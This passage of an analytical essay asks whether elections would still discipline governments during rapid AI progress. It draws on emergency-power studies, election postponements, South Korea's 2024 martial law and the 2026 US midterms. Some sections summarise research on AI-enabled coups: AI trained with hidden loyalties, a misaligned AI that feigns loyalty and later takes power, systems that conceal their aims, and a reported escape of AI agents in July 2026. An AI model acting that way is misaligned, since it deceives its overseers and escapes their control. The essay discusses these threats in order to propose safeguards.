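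A leader's approval during a crisis is also a poor guide to later votes. George H. W. Bush lost the November 1992 election with 37% of the vote, twenty months after his approval peaked, because Americans had come to care more about the economy than about Kuwait. Winston Churchill had the approval of 83% of Britons in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered. Two months later, Labour won 393 seats and removed him from office. Voters could admire his wartime leadership and still prefer another party to build houses and a health service.

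A crisis can hurt a government even when it comes just before an election. On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain voted, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The conservative government, which had led in the polls, blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and kept blaming it as evidence increasingly pointed to Islamists. The Socialists won the election. José Montalvo, in *Voting after the Bombings* (2011), compared the votes of Spaniards abroad, cast before the attack, with votes cast after it, and concluded that the attack had changed the result. Some of the anger was about Spain's part in the Iraq war, so the false accusation may not have been decisive. But the day before the vote, police made arrests that undermined the government's account. After an AI incident, voters might have to wait much longer for evidence like that.

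### Emergency powers and democratic decline

A rally only makes a leader more popular, but a declared emergency can also give her new legal powers. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90% of the world's constitutions have provisions for a state of emergency. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode while a state of emergency was in force.

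That is a large increase in what is usually a small risk. If a country's democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%. The estimate is fairly uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), used the same number of countries over the same years and put the increase at 59%.

The study compares years with and without emergencies and allows for other influences, including economic development and inequality, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a summary by the same researchers. But the emergencies were not randomly assigned. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare one as a convenient way to do it, and a rebellion may lead to both an emergency and repression. In either case, democratic erosion would be more common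 during emergencies even if the declarations did no harm. The 2019 paper itself describes emergencies as a possible symptom of an ailing democracy as well as something that may speed its decline.

Peltz finds in *The abuse of emergency provisions* that emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events are associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters are not. This suggests that declaring an emergency does not by itself damage democracy. An emergency in a takeoff would almost certainly be man-made, and leaders can argue over who is to blame for a cyberattack but not for an earthquake. Courts and opposition oversight also reduce the abuse of emergency powers.

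*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examines whether strong emergency powers encourage leaders to get into conflicts. A simple comparison would be misleading, because dangerous neighbours might lead a country both to adopt such powers and to fight more often. The study therefore uses the specificity of a country's constitution as an instrumental variable, something that affects the strength of the powers but should have no other connection to conflict. The study finds that emergency powers do give leaders a reason to foment conflict. This result depends on the assumption that specific constitutions don't differ from vague ones in other ways that matter for war, which is open to doubt.

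The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how the process worked in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016. Under two years of emergency rule, the government carried out mass purges, closed media outlets and replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. The government dismissed more than 140,000 people, according to Good Authority. Elections continued during the emergency, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won both the 2017 referendum on the new constitution and the 2018 presidential election. A purge on that scale would normally leave a state short of competent officials, but a government with advanced AI might not need them.

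The institute chose five countries where democracy had already declined substantially, so its comparison can't show how often emergencies end without harming democracy. It acknowledges that many democracies have survived emergencies intact. Hungary had been under some declared emergency since 2015, and its government still lost the election of April 2026.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy more by enlarging the state's repressive apparatus and corroding politics than through emergency powers themselves. In an AI emergency, for example, the government might build a surveillance system to find out who launched a cyberattack and keep using the system long afterwards.

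Congress has already considered an emergency power designed for AI. Giella reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. It would also authorise three senior administration officials to step in when an AI system was causing harm. This power might stop a disaster, but a president who directed the leading project could also use it to switch off competing models, including those her opponents relied on. The power would be safer if a court had to confirm each shutdown within a few days.

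### Elections postponed in wars and pandemics

A government in an emergency can also delay the vote. *When is it democratic to postpone an election?* (James and Alihodzic) cites a dataset that lists 144 states that experienced suspended elections between 1945 and 2015. Some of these delays were attempts to hold on to power, but others had the support of the government's opponents.

Britain was due to hold a general election by late 1940. Parliament instead passed a law each year from 1940 to 1944 extending its own term by a year, so the House of Commons elected in 1935 sat for almost ten years. The main parties governed together for most of the war and agreed not to contest each other's seats. By-elections continued, and independents won several of them. The Commons could still bring down a government, as it had in May 1940. Voters removed Churchill at the next general election, in 1945.

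Ukraine introduced martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion, and Ukrainian law doesn't allow national elections while it lasts. The country should have elected a parliament in October 2023 and a president in March 2024. On 26 October 2026, parliament extended martial law for another 90 days, until 29 January 2027, with 293 votes in favour (UNN, *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine*, 2026). It was the 21st such vote (Kravchenko, *The Verkhovna Rada extended martial law and mobilization for another 90 days*).

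Ukraine has good reasons to delay its elections. Russia occupies part of the country and attacks the rest, hundreds of thousands of soldiers are at the front, and millions of citizens live abroad. Even so, martial law, which lasts only 90 days at a time, has kept a president in office more than two years beyond his normal term. Parliament has renewed it each time because the war was obviously still going on. An emergency caused by AI progress might have no clearer end than this war.

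India is a more worrying case. Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in June 1975, jailed many of its opponents, and had parliament extend its own term past the election due in early 1976. When India finally voted in March 1977, she lost both her majority and her seat. But the election came a year late, and many of the takeoffs considered earlier would take less than a year.

The COVID-19 pandemic delayed far more elections than any recent war. International IDEA's *What happens after elections are postponed?* (2020) reports that at least 70 countries and territories postponed a national or local vote between February and August 2020. Most of these votes were later held. By February 2022, according to the organisation's *Global Overview of COVID-19 Impact on Elections*, at least 65 countries and territories had held votes they had postponed, and at least 160 had decided to hold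 a vote despite the virus.

James and Alihodzic found that turnout fell by an average of about six percentage points in national elections held between January and July 2020, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. But turnout rose by about eight points in South Korea, which provided masks, gloves, temperature checks and special polling stations for people with symptoms. More than a quarter of voters there cast their ballots early.

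The strongest precedent for voting in an emergency is the American presidential election of 1864, held during the Civil War. Abraham Lincoln wrote privately that August that he would probably lose, and his opponent's party wanted to negotiate peace. He didn't try to delay the vote. Many states let soldiers vote in their camps, and after Union troops captured Atlanta in September, Lincoln won 55% of the popular vote. Although the states in rebellion took no part, the government still risked losing an election when it believed that a loss could end the country.

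### Who can move an election

Lincoln had no legal power to delay the vote. Congress sets the date of federal elections by statute, and a president can't change it by declaring an emergency. A 2022 law lets a state extend voting for president after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, but only under rules that the state passed before election day. If Congress did change the date, the Twentieth Amendment would still end the president's term at noon on 20 January. Extending the term would take another amendment, which would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

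If there had been no presidential election by then, the Speaker of the House would normally become acting president. If there had been no House elections either, there would be no Speaker, because House terms end on 3 January. The job would then pass to the senior officer of the Senate, where about two-thirds of the members would still be in office. A president therefore gains nothing legally from cancelling an election, but she could still stay in power if the people who enforce the amendment obey her instead.

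Parliamentary systems usually make delay easier.

| Country | What a delay requires | When the government's mandate ends without an election |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An act of Congress | 20 January, whatever Congress decides |
| Britain | An act of Parliament, over which the House of Lords keeps a full veto | When the extension that Parliament has passed runs out |
| Canada | War, invasion or insurrection, real or feared, and objections from no more than a third of the House of Commons | When the extension runs out |
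| Germany | A "state of defence" after an armed attack, which normally needs two-thirds of the votes in parliament | Parliament's term ends six months after the state of defence does |
| Ukraine | Martial law, which parliament renews | When newly elected leaders take office after martial law |

Canada's rule usually gives the opposition a veto, because a governing party rarely holds two-thirds of the seats. It would work well in an AI emergency, provided the opposition had seen the evidence. Germany's rule covers an armed attack on German territory, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack would count. A parliament that delays an election can still dismiss the prime minister, while a president is much harder to remove.

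American states have more control over their own elections, and in 2001 New York briefly delayed a vote without extending anyone's time in office. *Election Emergencies* notes that the attacks of 11 September fell on the day of New York's primaries, which the state postponed by two weeks. The city's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, was very popular but barred from another term, and he asked to stay on for three extra months to manage the recovery. One of the main candidates to replace him refused, the state legislature did not act, and Giuliani left on 1 January.

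### When a delay is justified

James and Alihodzic argue that legality is not enough, since a law may allow an undemocratic delay or forbid a sensible one. They would ask how voting on time and voting later would each affect five things:

- whether voters can hear and discuss the arguments
- whether candidates compete on fair terms
- whether all groups of citizens can take part equally
- whether officials can run the election competently
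- whether people can rely on the rules about when elections happen

An election held on schedule during an emergency can favour the incumbent. During Poland's 2020 presidential campaign, President Andrzej Duda appeared on television at hospitals and border posts while lockdown kept his opponents from canvassing. But postponing an election also damages democracy. James and Alihodzic call this conflict the postponement paradox, and think delay is most dangerous in presidential systems, where terms are normally fixed.

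James and Alihodzic accept delaying an election to protect lives, but only for as long as officials need to make voting possible, since a leader could otherwise gain by making the emergency worse. Hungary's 2020 pandemic law failed this test because it ruled out elections and referendums until the state of emergency ended, and set no date for it to end. They also think the way a country reaches its decision may matter more than the decision itself. If all the parties discuss the options openly and help to choose, the losers have less reason to suspect a trick.

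Suppose a cyberattack wipes out the electronic voter lists in several American states the night before an election. Delaying the vote in those states by a week or two, to a date both parties accept, would pass these tests. Nigeria postponed its 2019 presidential election by a week for logistical reasons, five hours before polls were due to open. But suppose the lists are intact and the president wants a six-month delay because, she says, a takeoff is too dangerous a time to change governments. Nothing would be stopping people from voting, and if the takeoff lasted six months, the delay would let her make every important decision before they could vote.

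Governments also have plenty of warning that AI might disrupt a vote. James and Alihodzic regard a late postponement as close to a cancellation if officials had partisan motives and failed to prepare for a known threat. Paper ballots, printed voter lists and a few extra days of early voting would cost little and would remove most technical excuses for a delay.

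## Whether a government that loses would leave office

Paper ballots and printed voter lists help a country hold an election on time, but a government that loses may still refuse to accept the result, a possibility the argument's fourth premise includes. No higher authority can force a national government out of office, so political scientists use the government's own interests to explain why it leaves. In a self-enforcing election, the loser leaves because leaving serves its interests better than resisting.

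### Why losers usually accept defeat

The political scientist Adam Przeworski developed this idea in a 1991 book. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, from 1999, he illustrates it with a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. Voters can't reward or punish anyone, but the parties may still accept the result. A losing party that rebelled might take power at once, but it would suffer in the fighting, and it could win the next toss in a few years. The winner keeps tossing the coin because stopping would give the loser a reason to fight. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* quotes Przeworski's description of a secure democracy, where "all the losers want to do is to try again".

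Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, puts this argument into symbols. A party accepts elections if

(its chance of winning an election) ≥ (its chance of winning a fight) × (share of the country's income that survives the fight)

Suppose a party that controls the army has an 80% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 30% of the country's income. It would accept elections only if it expected to win at least 56% of them. If AI made victory certain and the fight destroyed only 10% of the country's income, the party would need to win 90% of elections, which no party in a competitive democracy can expect.

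In Przeworski's view, an election result shows roughly who would win a fight, since the side with more voters also has more people to fight for it. He recognized that this stops being true once war becomes professional and technical. Modern armies passed that point long ago, yet many countries with powerful armies still change governments peacefully. One reason is that their soldiers are citizens with their own views about whom to obey.

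Fearon objects that if elections only decided whose turn it was, a coin toss would work as well and cost much less. He thinks elections are useful because they coordinate citizens. A lone protester achieves nothing, and people who judge a government by their own circumstances can't tell how many others are angry. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* had already treated defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem too. A cancelled vote, or a losing government's refusal to leave office, is a breach that everyone can see at the same time.

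Even during a fast takeoff, citizens would all know if a president had lost an election and stayed in office, however little they understood about the AI project. But the takeoff might leave them less able to do anything about it.

In the published version of the paper, Fearon (2011) adds that a ruling faction which controls the army may prefer to fight after losing, because the winner can't credibly promise to compensate it later. A fight is less likely if today's losers have a good chance of winning in future. In a fast takeoff, both sides might doubt they would get another chance, since whoever governed for the next year could stay in power permanently.

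### When resisting pays

A leader who has lost an election can leave or resist. Leaving is worth L to her, which includes her freedom, her money and the chance that she or her party will return to power. Resistance succeeds with probability s. Success is worth W, the value of holding on, and failure costs her C, perhaps in the form of a long prison sentence. Resisting is the better gamble if s × W − (1 − s) × C is greater than L, which is the same as

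s > (L + C)/(W + C)

If L is 4, C is 20 and W is 10, the threshold is 24/30, or 0.8. A leader would resist only if she thought her chance of success was above 80%, and few leaders of established democracies could believe that. But suppose control of advanced AI raises W to 100, because holding on could now mean decades of power at home and perhaps dominance abroad. The threshold then falls to 24/120, or 0.2.

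The table shows how the threshold responds to other changes. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

| Situation | L | C | W | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| Office brings control of advanced AI | 4 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Advanced AI, but the law limits what a president can do with it | 4 | 20 | 30 | 48% |
| Advanced AI, and a penalty five times as severe for failed resistance | 4 | 100 | 100 | 52% |
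| No advanced AI, but she expects prison if she leaves | −10 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Advanced AI, and she expects prison if she leaves | −10 | 20 | 100 | 8% |

The threat of prison can thus make a leader either more or less likely to leave office. If it applies to leaders who resist defeat, it raises the threshold. If it applies to what a leader did earlier in her term, it gives her a reason to stay in office, where prosecutors can't easily reach her. A president who had already abused the AI project would be among the least willing to leave.

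AI could also raise s itself. Suppose resistance succeeds only if all five of a country's senior commanders obey an illegal order, and each has a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, s is about 17%, just below the lower threshold of 20%. Replacing one commander with AI that always obeyed the president would raise s to 24%, and replacing three would raise it to 49%.

Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson recommends in AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with a tenth of the army if the rest believed that everyone else had joined.

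### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. His party had lost a parliamentary election that April, and his opponents in the National Assembly were blocking his agenda. He had not lost a presidential election, but his attempt shows how much a leader who defies other institutions depends on the people who carry out his orders.

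Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, about 1,900 police officers blocked the way into the Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. More than 200 soldiers entered around midnight. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present voted to end it, including some from Yoon's own party. The vote would have failed if the soldiers had kept out 40 of them.

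Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after he declared it. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, gives some of the credit to the troops' hesitant, lukewarm response, along with the citizens who rushed to the Assembly and the lawmakers of both sides. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had told him by phone to have the lawmakers dragged out. His men did not do so. A colonel from another command testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

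Removing Yoon took much longer. The first impeachment vote failed because his party boycotted it. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* reports that the second, on 14 December, passed with 204 votes, four more than it needed. That vote suspended his powers, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that the decision was unanimous, although Yoon or his party had appointed some of the judges. His rival Lee Jae Myung won the election on 3 June, exactly six months after the declaration. Although the Assembly stopped Yoon overnight, a six-month takeoff would have been over by the time voters replaced him.

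Yoon also used a small loyal force to protect himself. In January 2025 his bodyguards turned away investigators who had come to arrest him. When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included this use of the guards. Yoon has appealed a separate life sentence for leading a rebellion. According to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, the ruling is due on 26 January 2027 and prosecutors are asking for the death penalty.

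Yoon took an enormous risk with a poor chance of success. He may have expected more obedience than he got, or he may not have weighed the costs. The resistance condition describes a leader who judges the chances and costs accurately, so even a high threshold may not deter a leader who misjudges or ignores them.

The people around a leader may also refuse illegal orders to avoid prison. Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was sentenced to 15 years in prison for allegedly helping him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in November 2026 because there was too little proof that he had meant to help. It sent the case back to a lower court, but he remained in detention (KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). An official who has seen this happen has good reason to refuse the next illegal order, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI system.

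### How AI could replace the people a leader needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country without much human help. The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuasion. Several of its scenarios also require armed forces that already make wide use of robots able to do everything a soldier does. No country had AI or robots like these in late 2026.

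A leader could openly have AI trained to obey her. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. It trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so some would carry out an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the commander in chief. American soldiers, by contrast, are strongly loyal to the constitution and expect the same of one another.

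Hidden loyalties would be harder to deal with. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces his researchers with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the army is using weapons designed by such systems. Auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI was much weaker than the company's. Researchers have already trained AI systems that conceal their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 Forethought judged such deception to be still basic and easy to discover.

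If AI systems had hidden loyalties, a peaceful handover might not transfer power. A defeated president could leave office on the appointed day but secretly keep control of the systems her successor believed he had inherited. If the systems were loyal to a company executive, neither candidate would really be in charge.

Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even without robots in the army. A president could restrict the most capable systems to a few officials, citing national security, and use them to find legal loopholes or plan how to resist leaving office. If the army did have robots, she might hack them, disabling some and commanding the rest. She might also have automated factories secretly build her a new force. Forethought thinks she wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that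 10% of the military's AI could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stay neutral could therefore help whoever acted first.

A six-month takeoff would probably end before factories had built enough robots to replace most soldiers. During the takeoff, exclusive access to AI for hacking and strategy would matter more than loyal robots. A defeated president could use AI to make a good plan for staying in office and still need soldiers to carry it out.

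A leader who lost an election and refused to leave would need the country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was widespread. Strikes and civil disobedience hurt a government that depends on people to run hospitals, ports and tax offices, but they would hurt much less if AI could do those jobs.

### Gradual democratic decline

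A government can also weaken democracy step by step before it loses an election, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters, changing the rules and removing checks on its power. Davidson calls this an "executive coup" when it leaves the leader with no effective checks. He thinks established democracies resist military coups well but are less secure against this kind of decline, and his main examples are Venezuela and Hungary.

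The governments of the two countries responded to defeat in opposite ways. In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the opposition published copies of tally sheets showing that Nicolás Maduro had lost heavily. The electoral authority declared him the winner anyway, the armed forces backed him, and he began another term in January 2025. Having human soldiers therefore does not guarantee that a defeated leader will leave office. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán conceded defeat in April 2026, which shows that elections can survive years of democratic decline.

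AI could speed up this process. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a government could examine every tax return its opponents had filed while ignoring those of its friends. It could do this without breaking any law, and each case might look justified to a court.

Replacing officials with AI would also remove their discretion. An official told to harass an opposition newspaper can delay, ask for written orders or tell a journalist. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that automating such decisions could help create a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to control. It also warns of the opposite, a state that loses authority because private groups with AGI have become too powerful. An election winner in such a state might take office without difficulty but find that the government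 could no longer do much.

Forethought is especially concerned about loyal AI in bodies such as electoral commissions. If the AI that counted votes and handled complaints favoured the president, citizens might never learn that she had lost. The election would then no longer give them the clear signal that Fearon's argument depends on. Paper ballots that people from every party can count by hand would preserve that signal, however advanced the government's AI became.

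### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

Designers of military AI could try to give it the reluctance that South Korea's soldiers showed. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse any request to plant hidden loyalties or get around security. It also wants large military operations to require several people's approval, so that no single commander could direct enough AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

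The martial law attempt in Seoul shows why "follow the law" is too vague an instruction for machines. Machines trained to obey President Yoon would presumably have sealed the Assembly's doors. Those trained to obey the law might have done the same, at least for a few hours, because the constitution allows a president to declare martial law and the Constitutional Court did not rule Yoon's declaration unlawful until four months later. A more specific rule, such as never stopping a legislature from meeting, would have worked better. If engineers could make machines follow that rule reliably, the machines would be safer than soldiers whose reaction nobody could predict.

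Designers could apply a similar rule to elections by making an American president's authority over military AI expire when her term ends. Somebody would still have to give the new president access, and if the election result were disputed, both sides would put enormous pressure on that person.

The same AI would also have to keep following its rules after the president came to dislike them. Anyone with the model weights and enough chips could retrain it to stop refusing. Forethought therefore recommends that several people review changes to the code and that independent auditors have access to the training data and the model's internals. A project could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies of the fingerprint in several places, which would reveal later tampering. These measures protect against senior insiders only if those insiders can't order everyone else to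 abandon the measures.

Even honest developers may struggle to make AI follow rules, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. An unreliable system might also fail a president who was counting on it. But Forethought points out that a misaligned AI could pretend to be loyal, help her seize power, and later take that power for itself.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives two reasons to think they would still help. A president can't change some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to the government. And many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so a safeguard that made seizing power harder might stop them from considering it.

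### Rich countries, rival institutions and competing projects

The historical record gives some grounds for confidence that a losing government would leave office. Przeworski found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an average income above $6,055 in 1985 prices, the level in Argentina when its democracy fell in 1976. In *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), he argues that people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy. South Korea fits this pattern, since its democracy survived the president's declaration of martial law in 2024.

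The pattern is less reassuring about gradual decline, since Turkey and Hungary were both above that income level when their governments weakened their democracies. Przeworski also found that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the legislature, and that presidential democracies had an expected life of 21 years, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones. The United States has lasted far longer than 21 years, so it is unusual in some respects, but its presidential system is not an advantage here.

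AI might also weaken the reason Przeworski gives for the pattern. In the resistance condition, wealth makes leaving peacefully more attractive and a failed fight more damaging. AI-driven growth would strengthen both effects, but W might grow much faster. A leader who controlled automated factories might also expect a fight to destroy little of what she valued.

Rival institutions are another obstacle to a leader who won't leave. *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) attributes Yoon's failure to the other branches of government. In the United States, a defeated president would face Congress, the courts and fifty state governments, which run the elections and have their own police. But courts and legislatures need people to enforce their decisions, and a president can take command of a state's National Guard. These institutions would be much stronger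 if they also had some control over the AI, such as the power to veto its use inside the country.

Competition between AI projects would help too. Forethought considers the danger significantly higher with a single project, because nobody else could match that project's AI or check it for hidden loyalties. It would prefer the armed forces to buy from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised system couldn't carry out a coup alone. But several projects offer little protection if the president can direct all of them, or if they all use one company's AI to design their systems.

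Competition between AI projects would be particularly useful after a change of government. A new president could ask one project to inspect the AI that another had built for her predecessor. If there were only one project, she might have to rely on the AI itself to tell her whether it was loyal to someone else.

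## The United States midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI was improving quickly and featured in many campaigns, so the vote gives some idea of how voters treat a government while the technology is changing.

AI was progressing rapidly at the time of the midterms, but not in a fast takeoff. AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research under human direction. Private companies owned the leading projects, so voters weren't judging a government that had its own superhuman AI. Voters could also see what angered them most, the data centres being built near their homes. They would have much less information about a secret state project.

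### The results

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026). They gained 45 House seats and will have their largest House majority since the 1990 election. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reports that three House races were still open on 2 December. Minnesota was recounting one with a margin of 324 votes, and Louisiana was due to hold runoffs for the other two on 12 December. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30.

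Some places voted on data centres directly. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in 10 states, from outright bans to advisory votes. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Another tracker counted 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen still to come.

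The 40 wins in 41 votes are weak evidence of national opinion, because places where nobody objected to data centres had little reason to hold a vote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. A local ban may also just move a project to another state or country. Still, where the measures were binding, voters made the decision themselves without having to wait for a new government.

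### What the AI industry's money achieved

Super PACs are political committees that can spend as much as they like on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, the biggest network, wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

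The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

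Most Republicans in close races whom either network supported also lost, though this may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans in general than with AI money. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so its victories would also be weak evidence of its influence. But the industry's spending clearly failed to produce a friendly Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

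### How much AI had to do with the result

The figure commentators quoted most came from an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which describes the network's own exit polls, also puts the share at over half.

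Other polls make AI look much less important. The Cato Institute cites an October poll in which under 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven issues. These results are consistent with the exit poll, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important.

It is also unclear what the 56% had in mind. Most accounts of the poll describe a question about AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one worried about superintelligence. In an August survey, researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, their article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15%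 their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is the best evidence that the issue affected votes, but many Democratic candidates attacked data centres, and people who already planned to vote for them may have picked up the opinion from the campaign. CBS News found that most Republicans didn't want a data centre nearby either, and they mostly voted Republican anyway.

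An exit poll can't settle this, because it records the reasons people give after voting and cannot show how they would have voted if AI had not been an issue. Suppose AI did matter to 56% of voters. If it made one in a hundred of them switch from the Republicans to the Democrats, it moved the national margin by about 1.1 percentage points; if it made one in twenty switch, the margin moved by 5.6 points. The poll results would be the same in both cases. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar districts with and without a planned data centre, or by interviewing the same voters several times during a campaign.

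The Republicans had many reasons to lose besides AI. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. Democrats gained 40 seats in Donald Trump's first midterm, in 2018, when AI was not an issue, so their gain of 45 in 2026 could have happened without it. Trump had also gone to war with Iran in February, which drove up fuel prices, according to Cyprus Mail's *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026). In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) describes, most voters thought the war was a mistake and that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy. Voters who felt worse off than two years earlier favoured the Democrats.

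AI probably helped the Democrats slightly across the country and perhaps more in a few races. In Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of its candidate, Jon Husted, who lost. But the share of voters who called the issue crucial or major was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi, all close to the national figure. The evidence doesn't support an investment analyst's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

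A survey of more than 100,000 voters, reported in WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), found that moderates overwhelmingly thought Congress was doing too little to check the president. This matters more for accountability than the exact effect of AI. Many of these moderates voted Democratic. They may not have had a view on how to govern AI, but they helped give Congress to people with a reason to question how the president was governing it.

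### What the executive did about AI

The president and his officials made most federal AI policy between the 2024 and 2026 elections. In June 2026, a directive from the executive led Anthropic to suspend one of its models, Fable 5. In late September, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, outside audits and regular talks about safety standards, all voluntary. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that Trump next ordered officials to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and then put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force on the subject.

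The administration also tried to stop states from making their own rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a proposed legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement, none of which is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that the executive has no power to override state law this way.

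The table lists the main federal actions up to early December, including two that came after the vote.

| Date | Action | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Order to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | A president's signature |
| 20 March 2026 | Framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Nothing, since it has no legal force |
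| June 2026 | Directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 | Withdrawing it |
| 1 July 2026 | FTC proposal to treat some state AI laws as overridden | Dropping the proposal |
| 29 September 2026 | Voluntary accord with AI companies | An announcement |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | An announcement |
| 19 November 2026 | Tighter controls on exports of AI chips and on remote access to them | A new rule |
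| 3 December 2026 | Law on building permits and data centres' electricity costs | A new law |

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counting from Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, three months after the election. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats complained that a task force was no substitute for enforceable rules.

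### Policy before and after the vote

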